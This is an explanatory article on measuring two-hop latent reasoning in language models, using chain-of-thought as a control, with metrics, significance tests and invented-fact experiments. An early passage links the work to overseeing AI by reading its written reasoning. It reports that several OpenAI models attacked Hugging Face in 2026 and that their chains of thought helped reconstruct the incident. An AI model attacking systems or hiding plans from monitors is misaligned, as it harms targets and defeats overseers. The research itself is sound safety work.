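# Chain-of-thought as a control condition in tests of latent reasoning

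## Two-hop questions and the causes of a wrong answer

A two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", requires chaining two facts. To answer this one, a language model needs to know that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented these people and this city, along with several hundred similar chains, and trained four language models on the facts. The models then answered questions about the single facts almost perfectly. When the models were told to reply with only the city, their accuracy on new two-hop questions stayed at chance, so the typical reply was a wrong city. When they were told to answer step by step, they usually gave the right city, in replies like "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing."

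Russ is the head entity (often written e1), which is named in the question. Hay is the bridge entity (e2), which links the two facts but is not named in the question, and Showing is the answer entity (e3). A chain of thought, or CoT, is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. Latent reasoning is combining the facts inside the network without writing the steps. To study latent reasoning, experimenters first ask a question in the direct-answer condition, where the model must reply at once, and then ask it again in the chain-of-thought condition, where the model may write first. The second run is a control that helps rule out explanations of a direct-answer failure other than poor latent reasoning, such as the model never having learned who Hay is.

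Much of the interest in two-hop questions comes from people who want to oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning. A model that can join facts only in writing would have to put a plan with many steps into text that a monitor can read, unlike one that can join them silently. When several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened, as the policy researcher Peter Wildeford pointed out in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

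### Tokens, layers and stored facts

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To choose the next token, it turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in current frontier models at around 100. The number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces the first word of an answer. A longer question gives the model more vectors to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

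Nearly all current models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts, which *LoKI* (2025) describes in simple terms. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that what the model has computed at "Russ" can reach "spouse". The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Leaving out some details, it computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

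where x is the vector at one position, W_up and W_down are large tables of numbers fixed during training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this as a memory lookup. Each row of the first table is a "key" that responds to some pattern in the text. Each key has a partner in the second table, a "value", which makes certain next tokens more likely. When the pattern turns up, the layer adds in the value.

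The numbers in these tables, the model's weights, start out random. During pretraining, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. If the text mentions the capital of Ireland often enough and in enough different ways, the model ends up completing "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training on chosen text. Balesni and colleagues used it to teach their models about Russ and Hay, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer so that the models would learn the fact rather than one sentence.

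Researchers have not yet settled exactly where a fact is stored in the weights. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, lists storage in the feed-forward layers as one of two main hypotheses. Experimenters therefore tend to define a stored fact by what the model does. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) follows an earlier convention that a model knows a fact if it can correctly fill in the blank in a sentence expressing it. This weak sense of "know" is the one that matters for two-hop tests. A model can know in this sense that Hay was born in Showing and still be unable to do anything else with the fact.

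To answer a two-hop question directly, a model has to complete both hops within a forward pass. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how models complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The early layers resolve "the performer of Imagine" to John Lennon, and later layers then get from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The hops have to happen in this order because the model can't look up Lennon's spouse until it has identified Lennon. In some cases, the model may therefore identify the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about the spouse, even though earlier layers do.

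Writing out the intermediate answer avoids this problem. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the next forward pass starts at the bottom layer with "John Lennon" in its input, as if the user had typed it, so every layer is available for the second lookup. The remaining task is close to answering a one-hop question about Lennon's spouse.

Some recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are looped (or recurrent) transformers. They feed the vectors from higher layers back into lower ones for another round of processing. This could give a model a second chance to look up facts stored in its early layers, without producing any intermediate text for people to read.

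### Five causes of a wrong direct answer

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, collected wrong direct answers from Meta's small open model LLaMA-2-7B on two-hop questions where it had answered both component questions correctly. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, the model answered "France". Asked for the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated, it named Los Angeles or New York. Asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, it answered "Italy", which is Chinaglia's own country. The expected answer was England, because the sport is association football.

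Answers like "France", which stop at the bridge entity, were the most common kind, at 36% of the 200 examples that Li and colleagues sorted. But "France" is compatible with more than one story. Perhaps the model found the bridge entity and could not carry out the second lookup in time. Perhaps it took the question to be asking for a country. Li and colleagues looked inside the network and favor something like the first story, because the signal for France showed up in the middle layers more weakly than it did when the question named France outright. The answer alone would not have settled it. In general, a wrong direct answer can come from any of these:

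1. The model lacks one of the two facts.
2. It has both facts but cannot join them in any format, written steps included.
3. It can join them, but only by writing out the steps.
4. It misreads the question, for example by answering about Russ when the question is about Russ's spouse.
5. The prompt suppresses an ability that the model has.

Only the third cause is the limit on latent reasoning that the experiment is meant to detect. The fifth is plausible because an instruction to reply with only one word is unusual for a model whose training rewarded long reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff list it among the reasons their scores for answers without written reasoning may be too low.

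The single-hop check deals with the first cause. The experimenter asks "Who is Russ married to?" and "In which city was Hay born?" as separate questions, and sets aside any two-hop question for which the model misses either one. Skipping this step can badly distort the results. Suppose a model knows 80% of the first facts and 80% of the second facts, independently of each other. It then has both facts for only 64% of the two-hop questions, and cannot work out the rest even if it joins facts perfectly. The check also helps a little with the fifth cause. If the model correctly answers the single questions in the same terse format, then terseness at least does not block recall. The check does not test whether the model can join facts.

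The chain-of-thought condition serves this purpose. If a model fails when answering directly but reaches Showing by way of Hay in writing, it evidently had both facts, could join them in some format, and could understand the question. This removes the second cause and most of the fourth. Some of the fourth remains because writing first gives the model a second look at the question, which it might misread only when answering directly. When the written answer is also wrong, the single-hop check distinguishes a model that lacks the facts from one that has them but cannot combine them or cannot parse the question.

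Neither test rules out the fifth cause. Only one of the two conditions demands an immediate answer, so that demand cannot be held constant, and any errors its wording causes will look just like failures of latent reasoning.

### Press and colleagues and the compositionality gap

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022) introduced the standard measure of the problem. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly, so measuring it requires asking the single-hop questions too.

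Compositional Celebrities is a set of questions designed to combine facts that a model would probably know in ways it had probably never seen. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024), which reused 6,547 of the questions, describes each one as asking for an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, such as the country's calling code. For Frida Kahlo, the chain would run from Kahlo to Mexico to 52. Many texts give Kahlo's birthplace and many give Mexico's calling code, but hardly anyone has had reason to write down the calling code of Kahlo's birthplace. A model that answers 52 is therefore unlikely to be reciting a memorized answer, although guessing the country from her name alone could still help it.

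Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, a series of OpenAI models of different sizes, on such questions. Larger models did better on both the single facts and the two-hop questions, but they improved more slowly on the two-hop questions, and the compositionality gap did not shrink. Li and colleagues give the failure rate as roughly 40%. Press and colleagues took the lack of shrinkage to mean that more powerful models memorize and recall more facts without getting correspondingly better at joining them. This interpretation is open to some doubt, because a larger model passes the single-hop check on more questions, presumably including ones about more obscure people. The gaps for large and small models therefore cover different sets of questions, and the gap could stay flat even if larger models made some progress on the easier ones.

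Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap, and self-ask, a method that Press and colleagues introduced, narrowed it further. In self-ask, the prompt leads the model to write a follow-up question (where was Kahlo born?), answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original question. Press and colleagues also used a search engine to answer the follow-up questions, which raised accuracy again. But a search engine can supply a fact that the model never had, so with one in the control condition, the experimenter could no longer tell a missing fact from a failure to combine two known ones.

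As their paper's title suggests, Press and colleagues presented written reasoning mainly as a remedy for wrong answers. Later experimenters used the same comparison to diagnose the cause of those answers. If a model answers correctly when it writes out the steps, then it did not fail without them because it lacked the facts.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap does shrink with size in model families newer than GPT-3. In Llama 3, it fell from 72% in the smallest model they tested (1 billion parameters, or weights) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Their tasks include arithmetic and translation as well as factual recall, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 40%. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform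 Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had already found a possible reason why size alone might not help much. In the three LLaMA-2 models they examined, the larger models recalled the bridge entity internally clearly more often, but their use of it for the second hop stayed about the same.

Models have since become much better at answering directly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) found that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of a new set of two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%, or 60% when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300. By September 2026, two-hop questions were no longer difficult for the best models. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) tried a question that leads from the capitals on the Danube to an airport, then to the inventor it is named after, and finally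 to a chemical element. GPT-6 Astra immediately gave the right element in 70% of 50 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Subramani suspects that the looped design is responsible, whereas OpenAI says the model is simply more intelligent.

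## Conditions, scores and the inference they support

A full test asks the model at least four questions for each chain of facts: the two single-hop checks, and the two-hop question once in each condition. Experimenters using real facts also ask the two-hop question with a piece missing, to find items the model can guess. The direct and step-by-step answers are then compared for each item.

### Putting the questions

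The single-hop checks come first because they decide which items count. Usually an item counts if the model answers each of its two single-hop questions correctly once. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) shows why these checks are needed. Its models could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but in most training setups they rarely answered correctly when asked for "the birthday of X's friend". Without the checks, a reader could attribute all of those failures to missing facts.

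In the direct-answer condition, the experimenter has to make sure that the model answers immediately. Balesni and colleagues instructed the models to write nothing before or after the answer, and began every prompt with the same 20 worked examples. With the open models, they also blocked every token that was not part of a valid answer, so the model could write only a city. They rejected any reply that contained the bridge entity, because in a reply like "Hay, who was born in Showing" the model has already written out the first step.

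Some published "standard" conditions still allow written reasoning. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions about the dates of historical events in *Composition Collapse*. In the standard runs, they switched off the built-in thinking mode of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but their prompt still asked for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. With thinking on, the model corrected 70–75% of its earlier failures. This compares long reasoning with short reasoning, so it doesn't show how the model would have done with none.

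The chain-of-thought condition should keep the model, the question and the scoring rule the same and change only whether the model may write out its reasoning. Keeping the model the same is easy to get wrong, since companies sell "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models side by side. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two such pairs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed on 31% of the questions whose parts it could answer, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o. The models in each pair also had different training, so these comparisons are useful for choosing a model but can't serve as a control condition. Khandelwal and Pavlick say that they can only speculate about what caused o4-mini's improvement.

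A model can get some items right without chaining anything. Biran and colleagues looked for these items by deleting parts of the question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also ran "The spouse of the performer is", which has no head entity, and "The spouse of Imagine is", which has no first relation. If the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either one, they removed the item. That answer to the first prompt suggests that the model is naming a popular person, while the same answer to the second suggests that it associates the song directly with Ono. Depending on the model, between 70,334 and 74,056 of the 82,020 questions remained, so the filter removed about 10% to 14%.

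Biran and colleagues ran this test on every item, whether or not the model had answered the full question correctly. This is the right approach, because checking only the correct direct answers can only lower the direct score. The test can exclude too many items, since a model that guesses Ono from the fragment might still have worked out the answer when given the full question. It can also miss an answer that the model memorized together with the whole question.

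### The scores, with an invented example

Suppose that an experimenter asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions and finds that it knows both facts for 600 of them. (All of the numbers in this example are invented.) On those 600, the two conditions come out like this:

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CoT answer right | a = 110 | b = 420 |
| CoT answer wrong | c = 10 | d = 60 |

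Write K for the number of questions whose component facts the model knows, so that K = a + b + c + d = 600. Latent composability is the share of these that the model answers correctly when it answers directly, and CoT composability is the share that it answers correctly with written steps:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{a+c}{K} = \frac{120}{600} = 20\%$$

$$\text{CoT composability} = \frac{a+b}{K} = \frac{530}{600} = 88.3\%$$

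The CoT gap is the accuracy with CoT minus the accuracy without it, on the same questions. The 110 questions that the model gets right both ways cancel out, which leaves

$$\text{CoT gap} = \frac{(a+b)-(a+c)}{K} = \frac{b-c}{K} = \frac{410}{600} = 68.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

The compositionality gap, the measure from Press and colleagues, involves only one condition at a time. For direct answers it is

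$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{b+d}{K} = \frac{480}{600} = 80\%$$

which is just 100% minus the latent composability. The names are confusingly similar, and the two gaps answer different questions. A compositionality gap of 80% means that the model usually fails to combine facts it has when it answers directly. The CoT gap is about how much of that failure goes away when the model can write. If the model had also failed every question with CoT, the compositionality gap could still be 80%, while the CoT gap would be negative.

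The size of the compositionality gap also depends on how it is defined. Khandelwal and Pavlick first define it as a "proportion of examples", which could mean 480 out of all 1,000 questions, or 48%. The percentages they then report use only the questions whose parts the model can answer, which here gives 80%. Yu and colleagues describe the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy, which would give a third number. Gaps from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

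The CoT gap also depends on whether the experimenter applied the single-hop checks. If the model gets none of the other 400 questions right in either condition, its scores on the full 1,000 are 12% and 53%, and the gap is 41 points instead of 68. The same model has a smaller gap because each of the 400 added questions requires a fact it lacks, with or without CoT.

Now run the deletion test on the 600 questions. Say it flags 30 that the model also answers with the head entity missing, and that all 30 come from the cell where both conditions succeed. Removing them leaves 570:

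$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{80+10}{570} = 15.8\% \qquad \text{CoT composability} = \frac{80+420}{570} = 87.7\%$$

Removing the guessable items lowers the direct score by about a fifth, barely changes the CoT score, and widens the CoT gap to 71.9 points. This is typical when direct answering is weak, because a few dozen correct guesses make up a much larger share of a low score than of a high one. Leaving guessable items in therefore tends to make a model look better at latent reasoning than it is, and makes the gap look smaller.

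### Chance and noise

Whether 15.8% is a high score depends on what a model could score by guessing. If a third of the parks in a test are in the United States, a model that answers "Washington, D.C." to every question about the capital of a park's country will score 33% without using the park's name. A fair baseline is therefore the score from always giving the test's most common answer, which can be far above the score from picking an answer at random.

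The chance baseline can change how a result reads. The shortest questions that Yu and colleagues used ask which of two events came first. One of their models, DeepHermes-3, reliably knew the dates and still got 9 of 19 wrong, or 47%. A coin would get nine or ten wrong. A failure rate of 47% sounds like an ability that works half the time, but on a question with two options it is compatible with no ability to compare the dates at all. (These questions also compare two facts side by side, with no bridge entity to find, so a model could do well on them and badly on Russ's spouse.)

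Accuracy can also hide a weak ability. A model that gives the right city a probability of 3% and some wrong city 5% will answer wrongly, though it may have partly inferred the right one. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the correct answers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives them, so a lower loss means a better prediction. They then shuffled the answers among the questions and measured the loss again. If a model could infer even weakly where Russ's spouse in particular was born, the true answers should have had a lower loss than the shuffled ones. For the two models where they could measure it, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so this measurement showed no sign of even a weak ability.

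The remaining worry is luck in which questions the experimenter happened to ask. Both conditions use the same questions, so the right test is a paired one, and the usual choice is McNemar's test. It uses only the items where the conditions disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which uses it to compare two ways of scoring a model on the same sentences, gives the statistic as

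$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

In the invented example, b is 420 and c is 10, so

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(410-1)^2}{430} \approx 389$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If writing made no difference, each item on which the conditions disagree would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split of 420 to 10 would be practically impossible. The 30 guessable items don't affect this test, because the model got them right in both conditions.

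When the conditions disagree on only a few items, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does in comparing two models on Yiddish. Small tests have little statistical power. Even if all five of five disagreements favor CoT, the two-sided probability is 6%. With six out of six, it is 3%.

McNemar's test tells the experimenter whether there is a difference, and a confidence interval tells how large it might be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences:

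$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{CoT}} - s_{\text{direct}})}{n}}$$

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of questions. For the 570 questions this comes to about 2 points, so the 95% interval for the CoT gap runs from roughly 68 to 76 points.

Pairing usually narrows the interval, because questions that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other. By Miller's formula, if the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that also averaging over repeated answers lets an experimenter detect differences several times smaller. In the invented example, pairing hardly narrows the interval, because the model's direct success rate is almost the same on questions it gets right with CoT as on those it gets wrong. This doesn't matter there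 because the effect is so large, but it would matter to an experimenter trying to tell a gap of 3 points from none.

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but two-hop questions often aren't. Ten questions might share a bridge entity, and if the model handles that entity badly, it may fail all ten. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Tripling the standard error in the example would widen the interval to between about 60 and 84 points. That interval still excludes zero, but with the same correction, the intervals for many smaller published differences might include it.

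The answers themselves are also noisy, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Balesni and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both avoided this by always taking the model's most likely token (a "temperature" of zero). Miller advises against doing so merely to reduce noise, because it turns a question the model would get right 60% of the time into a success and one it would get right 40% of the time into a failure, which can exaggerate the differences between questions. Miller would instead read the probability of the right answer directly from the model when there is no written reasoning, but when there is, the experimenter has to ask several times and average the results.

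Rewording the questions adds variation that none of these formulas cover. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains such as Hamlet to Denmark to Copenhagen. The models knew nearly all of the single facts but could combine only about half of them. Qwen3-1.7B got 12 of the 20 right in one phrasing and 14 in another. With so few questions, the 95% interval around 12 out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%, so the result shows little more than that the model sometimes fails.

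### Four outcomes

Once the scores are reliable, the comparison has four possible outcomes. The table gives the minimum inference that each outcome supports for a set of questions that passed the single-hop checks.

| Direct | CoT | Narrowest conclusion | What the conclusion assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can give these answers without writing out steps. | The model had no hidden place to write. To call this latent composition, the experimenter must also rule out guesses and memorized answers. |
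| Low | High | The model can use the two facts together when it writes, so missing facts do not explain these direct failures. | The right answers with CoT come from combining the facts, and the scoring is equally strict in both conditions. |
| Low | Low | The model did not get the answers in either of the formats tried. | The answer key is correct and the scoring recognizes right answers. |
| High | Low | The request to write made the model's answers worse. | The scoring can find the final answer in a long reply. |

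These outcomes describe whole sets of questions, but results can differ between questions within a set. The invented model clearly has low direct accuracy and high CoT accuracy, yet it failed 60 questions under both conditions. The inference from CoT success applies only to the 420 questions it answered correctly with CoT but not directly, and not to the 60 it failed both ways.

For those 420, the argument is fairly strong as long as the model reached the answer through the bridge entity, which the experimenter can check by reading the steps. If the model writes that Russ is married to somebody else and still answers "Showing", it got lucky, and the item shouldn't count as evidence that it combined anything.

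The argument doesn't establish why direct answering failed. Permission to write changes several things at once. The model gets more computation before it answers, it may recall the individual facts better, and it has the name "Hay" in its context as text. It is also following a different, perhaps more familiar, instruction. Any of these could explain the difference. The most natural reading is that the model needed to write out the bridge entity, and this may well be correct in most cases, but the result shows only that the model got the answer when it was allowed to write.

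When both scores are low, even less follows about latent reasoning. The model failed even when it could write out its reasoning, so whatever stopped it there could also be stopping it in the direct condition. It may have misunderstood the question, for example, or passed one of the single-hop checks by luck. The low direct score is therefore consistent with the model having no latent reasoning ability or a good one, though people sometimes read it as showing that the model has none.

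The fault can also be in the test. Yu and colleagues found that with thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell to 4% on questions about ordering events but stayed at 53% on questions about which event followed another. They conclude that some kinds of chain remain hard even with extended reasoning. Their sample question of the second kind asks which of four events happened after the signing of the Magna Carta in 1215. Both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press did. If the answer key accepts only one of them, a model that reasons correctly can still be marked wrong. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures from their standard runs and judged that in 70, the model's reasoning was substantially correct and the scoring or format caused the failure.

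Whole sets of questions rarely show high direct accuracy with low CoT accuracy, but most experiments include a few items that the model answers correctly only in the direct condition, such as the 10 in the example. On some of these, the model writes a wrong first step in the CoT condition and then follows it. On others, the direct answer was a lucky guess, and the model reached a different answer when it wrote out its reasoning. A large number of such items would be a reason to suspect the CoT prompt, or a scoring program that takes the first city in a reply instead of the last.

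If both scores are high, the evidence for latent reasoning comes mainly from the direct score, and the CoT condition adds little beyond confirming that the questions make sense. However, the high scores may come from shortcuts. A model that has often read "Yoko Ono" next to "Imagine" will do well in both conditions on a question that connects them, and comparing the two scores cannot reveal the shortcut.

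### What the single-hop checks select

All of these scores are computed on the K questions that passed the single-hop checks. The checks remove all or most failures caused by missing knowledge, but they also change which questions are in the test.

The questions that pass are easier than the ones that don't. A model is more likely to have learned the birthplace of a famous person than of an obscure one, so the 600 questions in the example will lean toward famous people. Facts about famous people are also more likely to appear together in the training text, which makes shortcuts more likely. The 20% rate may therefore not hold for the other 400 pairs of facts, even after training the model on the missing ones.

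Some questions also get into the test through lucky guesses. A model that always guesses London for a British birthplace will pass a good number of checks without knowing anything about the people. To measure how common unreliable passes are, Yu and colleagues required the model to answer every paraphrase of a fact correctly, which eliminated between 15% and 44% of the items that had passed the usual check. Without the stricter check, the models' overall failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher. So a modest share of the apparent failures to combine facts comes from unreliable recall.

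But a stricter check also makes the selection worse, because only the best-known facts pass it. When Yu and colleagues tried three base models (models pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions), fewer than five questions passed at each chain length, too few to measure anything. This is probably more because base models handle long instructions with a fixed answer format poorly than because they lack the knowledge.

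The format of the check can affect other models' results too. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B think, the share of single facts it answered consistently fell from 87.7% to 82.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share by 10 points. An experimenter who repeats the single-hop checks in each condition will therefore get two different sets of questions, and the comparison will no longer be paired. It is safer to run the checks once and use the resulting list of questions in both conditions.

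A fixed list solves the problem within one model but not between models, because each model knows different things. Two models can therefore have the same latent composability even when one is better at combining facts. The invented model knows both facts for 600 questions and answers 120 of them directly. Suppose a larger model knows both facts for 900 and answers 180, so that both have a latent composability of 20%. Suppose also that the 900 include all of the smaller model's 600, and that the larger model gets 162 of those right and only 18 of the other 300. On the questions that both models know, it scores 27% against the smaller model's 20%. Its overall score is lower because it includes the 300 harder questions.

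The remedy is to compare models only on the questions whose component facts all of them know, a measure sometimes called comparative composability. If M₁ and M₂ are two models, and K(M) is the set of questions for which model M passes both single-hop checks, then the score for M₁ is

$$\frac{\text{questions in } K(M_1) \cap K(M_2) \text{ that } M_1 \text{ answers correctly}}{\text{questions in } K(M_1) \cap K(M_2)}$$

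and likewise for M₂. The same formula works for direct answers and for CoT.

Matching models by how much they know is not a substitute for this, because they may still know different things. Yu and colleagues compared three models that each answered 88–90% of the single facts consistently. The models failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions about two events, but a different number of questions passed the checks for each model (17, 25 and 19). The difference between 0% and 47% is probably too large to come from the choice of questions alone, but the difference between 0% and 12% could, since it amounts to three wrong answers.

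The kind of question matters as much as how well known the facts are. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the compositionality gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks for the smallest Llama 3 model they studied closely. Results on SOCRATES, a set of two-hop questions built to exclude shortcuts, also vary widely with the type of bridge entity. A model could look better at latent reasoning only because it knows more about countries than about universities. A common set of questions removes this problem as well.

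However, the common set shrinks with every model added, and the weakest model determines what stays in it. With a dozen models of very different sizes, the experimenter may be left with a few hundred questions about capitals and film stars, the ones the models are most likely to have memorized. Experimenters can avoid this trade-off by inventing facts and teaching the same ones to every model.

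## Experiments with invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented a person named Russ, a spouse named Hay, and Hay's birthplace, the city of Showing. A model that correctly names the birthplace of Russ's spouse therefore can't be repeating an answer from its pretraining text, or relying on a loose association it learned there between Russ and Showing, as it could with "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono". The researchers also wrote the fine-tuning text and kept Russ and Showing out of the same training example, so the model can connect the two only through Hay.

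A success with invented facts is much easier to interpret than a failure. A model that does better than guessing must have used both facts, but one that fails may either be unable to join facts without writing out the steps or have learned these particular facts in an unusual way. A famous person appears in many contexts in pretraining data, while Hay appeared in only two in the fine-tuning data, as Russ's spouse and as someone born in Showing.

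### The 693 chains

In their first experiment, Balesni and colleagues used 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse, and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once step by step. These examples were meant to teach the models to answer two-hop questions in both formats. For the other 243, the training data included only the two single facts. The experimenters saved the two-hop questions about these triplets for the test, to see whether the models could apply what they had learned to new chains.

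Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which gives

$$450 \times 4 \times 30 + 243 \times 2 \times 30 = 68{,}580$$

training examples. The open models went through them once. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) shows why the rewording matters. Its models learned to reproduce invented biographies almost perfectly, then practiced answering questions about half of the people. Unless the biographies had come in varied forms, the models could answer practically no questions about the other half.

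The names are odd because Balesni and colleagues wanted each name to be a single Llama 3 token, and most short tokens are ordinary words. Other characters are called Virgin, View and Just.

All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) recalled single facts almost perfectly, but the test reused questions from the training data, so a model could pass by memorizing question and answer together. The chain-of-thought condition is stronger evidence that the models learned the facts, because it used two-hop questions they had never seen. To answer these, the models had to produce Hay's name and then Hay's birthplace in the middle of a new sentence, and they usually did. When they had to answer directly, all four stayed at chance.

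GPT-4o did worse with CoT than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues suspect the cause is OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which seems to work less well for teaching GPT-4o new facts. Both models were equally bad at answering directly, so GPT-4o's lower score on the CoT control gives it a smaller gap between the two conditions. Someone comparing only the gaps might wrongly conclude that GPT-4o depends less on written reasoning.

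### What the loss adds

If the models had learned to combine facts even slightly, the loss could have fallen before accuracy rose. In a hypothetical test with 100 possible cities, a model that guesses uniformly gives each city a probability of 1%, so its loss on the right answer is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If it raises the right city's probability to 3%, the loss falls to about 3.5, even if it still ranks a wrong city first every time.

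But the loss can also fall because the model has learned which words are cities. Comparing the loss on the true answers with the loss on shuffled answers controls for this, because a model that knows only that the answer is a city does equally well on both. In Llama and Qwen, the two losses stayed close throughout training.

### The control had to be trained

Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on two reduced versions of the data, with these results:

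| Training data | Single facts | Two-hop with CoT | Two-hop, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts, direct examples and CoT examples | High | High | Chance |
| Single facts and direct examples | High | Much lower | Chance |
| Single facts only | High | Much lower | Chance |

The good CoT score in the main experiment therefore depended on step-by-step examples in the training data. Without them, the model would have learned the facts but done badly in both conditions. The top row shows that the same model could combine the facts after seeing 450 worked chains, so it would have been wrong to conclude that it could not combine them in any format. Direct accuracy was at chance in all three runs, and the gap between CoT and direct accuracy shrank only because CoT accuracy fell, so it would also have been wrong to conclude that written reasoning hardly helps.

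It isn't clear why the CoT score fell so far. Llama 3 8B could already reason step by step about ordinary questions before this training. Perhaps training on tens of thousands of short answers made it less likely to do so, or perhaps it learned the facts in a form that it could recall only when asked about them one at a time. The written replies could help to tell these explanations apart. Replies that give a city without any reasoning would support the first, and replies that name the wrong spouse would support the second.

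Training the models to answer with chain-of-thought does not make the comparison unfair, because they were also trained on equally many examples of direct answers. From the same 450 chains, they learned a general method for answering with chain-of-thought but nothing they could transfer when answering directly.

Even a trained control can fail on new items. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers from scratch on facts about fictional people. With CoT, the models never learned to answer two-hop questions about a person who had not been the head entity of a two-hop question in training, even though the training data included all the single-hop facts about that person. For most other kinds of held-out item, some training runs succeeded and others failed, with no clear pattern. Johnston and colleagues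 suspect that the models had learned two competing tendencies, to follow the chain and to avoid names that had never appeared at that point in an answer.

### Both facts in one place

Direct answers improved when Balesni and colleagues presented the two facts together. In one version, a single training document stated that Russ was married to Hay and, in the next sentence, that Hay was born in Showing. In another, the prompt contained both facts at test time. The models could answer directly in both cases.

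Putting the facts in the prompt means the model doesn't need to retrieve them from its weights, but it doesn't guarantee success. A later part of the biography series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on a prompt with three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had only been pretrained, whereas Balesni and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions.

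Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. When Yu and colleagues put invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B's prompt, the model correctly answered 94–97% of questions about object locations, 73–79% of those about family relations, and none of those that required adding up numerical differences.

The result for facts in one training document is harder to interpret. Related facts rarely come in consecutive sentences in real pretraining text, so Balesni and colleagues put other material between them. Remarks about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered direct accuracy to about 5%, still above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was still lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones. The loss detected a difference that accuracy missed, which makes the flat loss in the first experiment more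 convincing.

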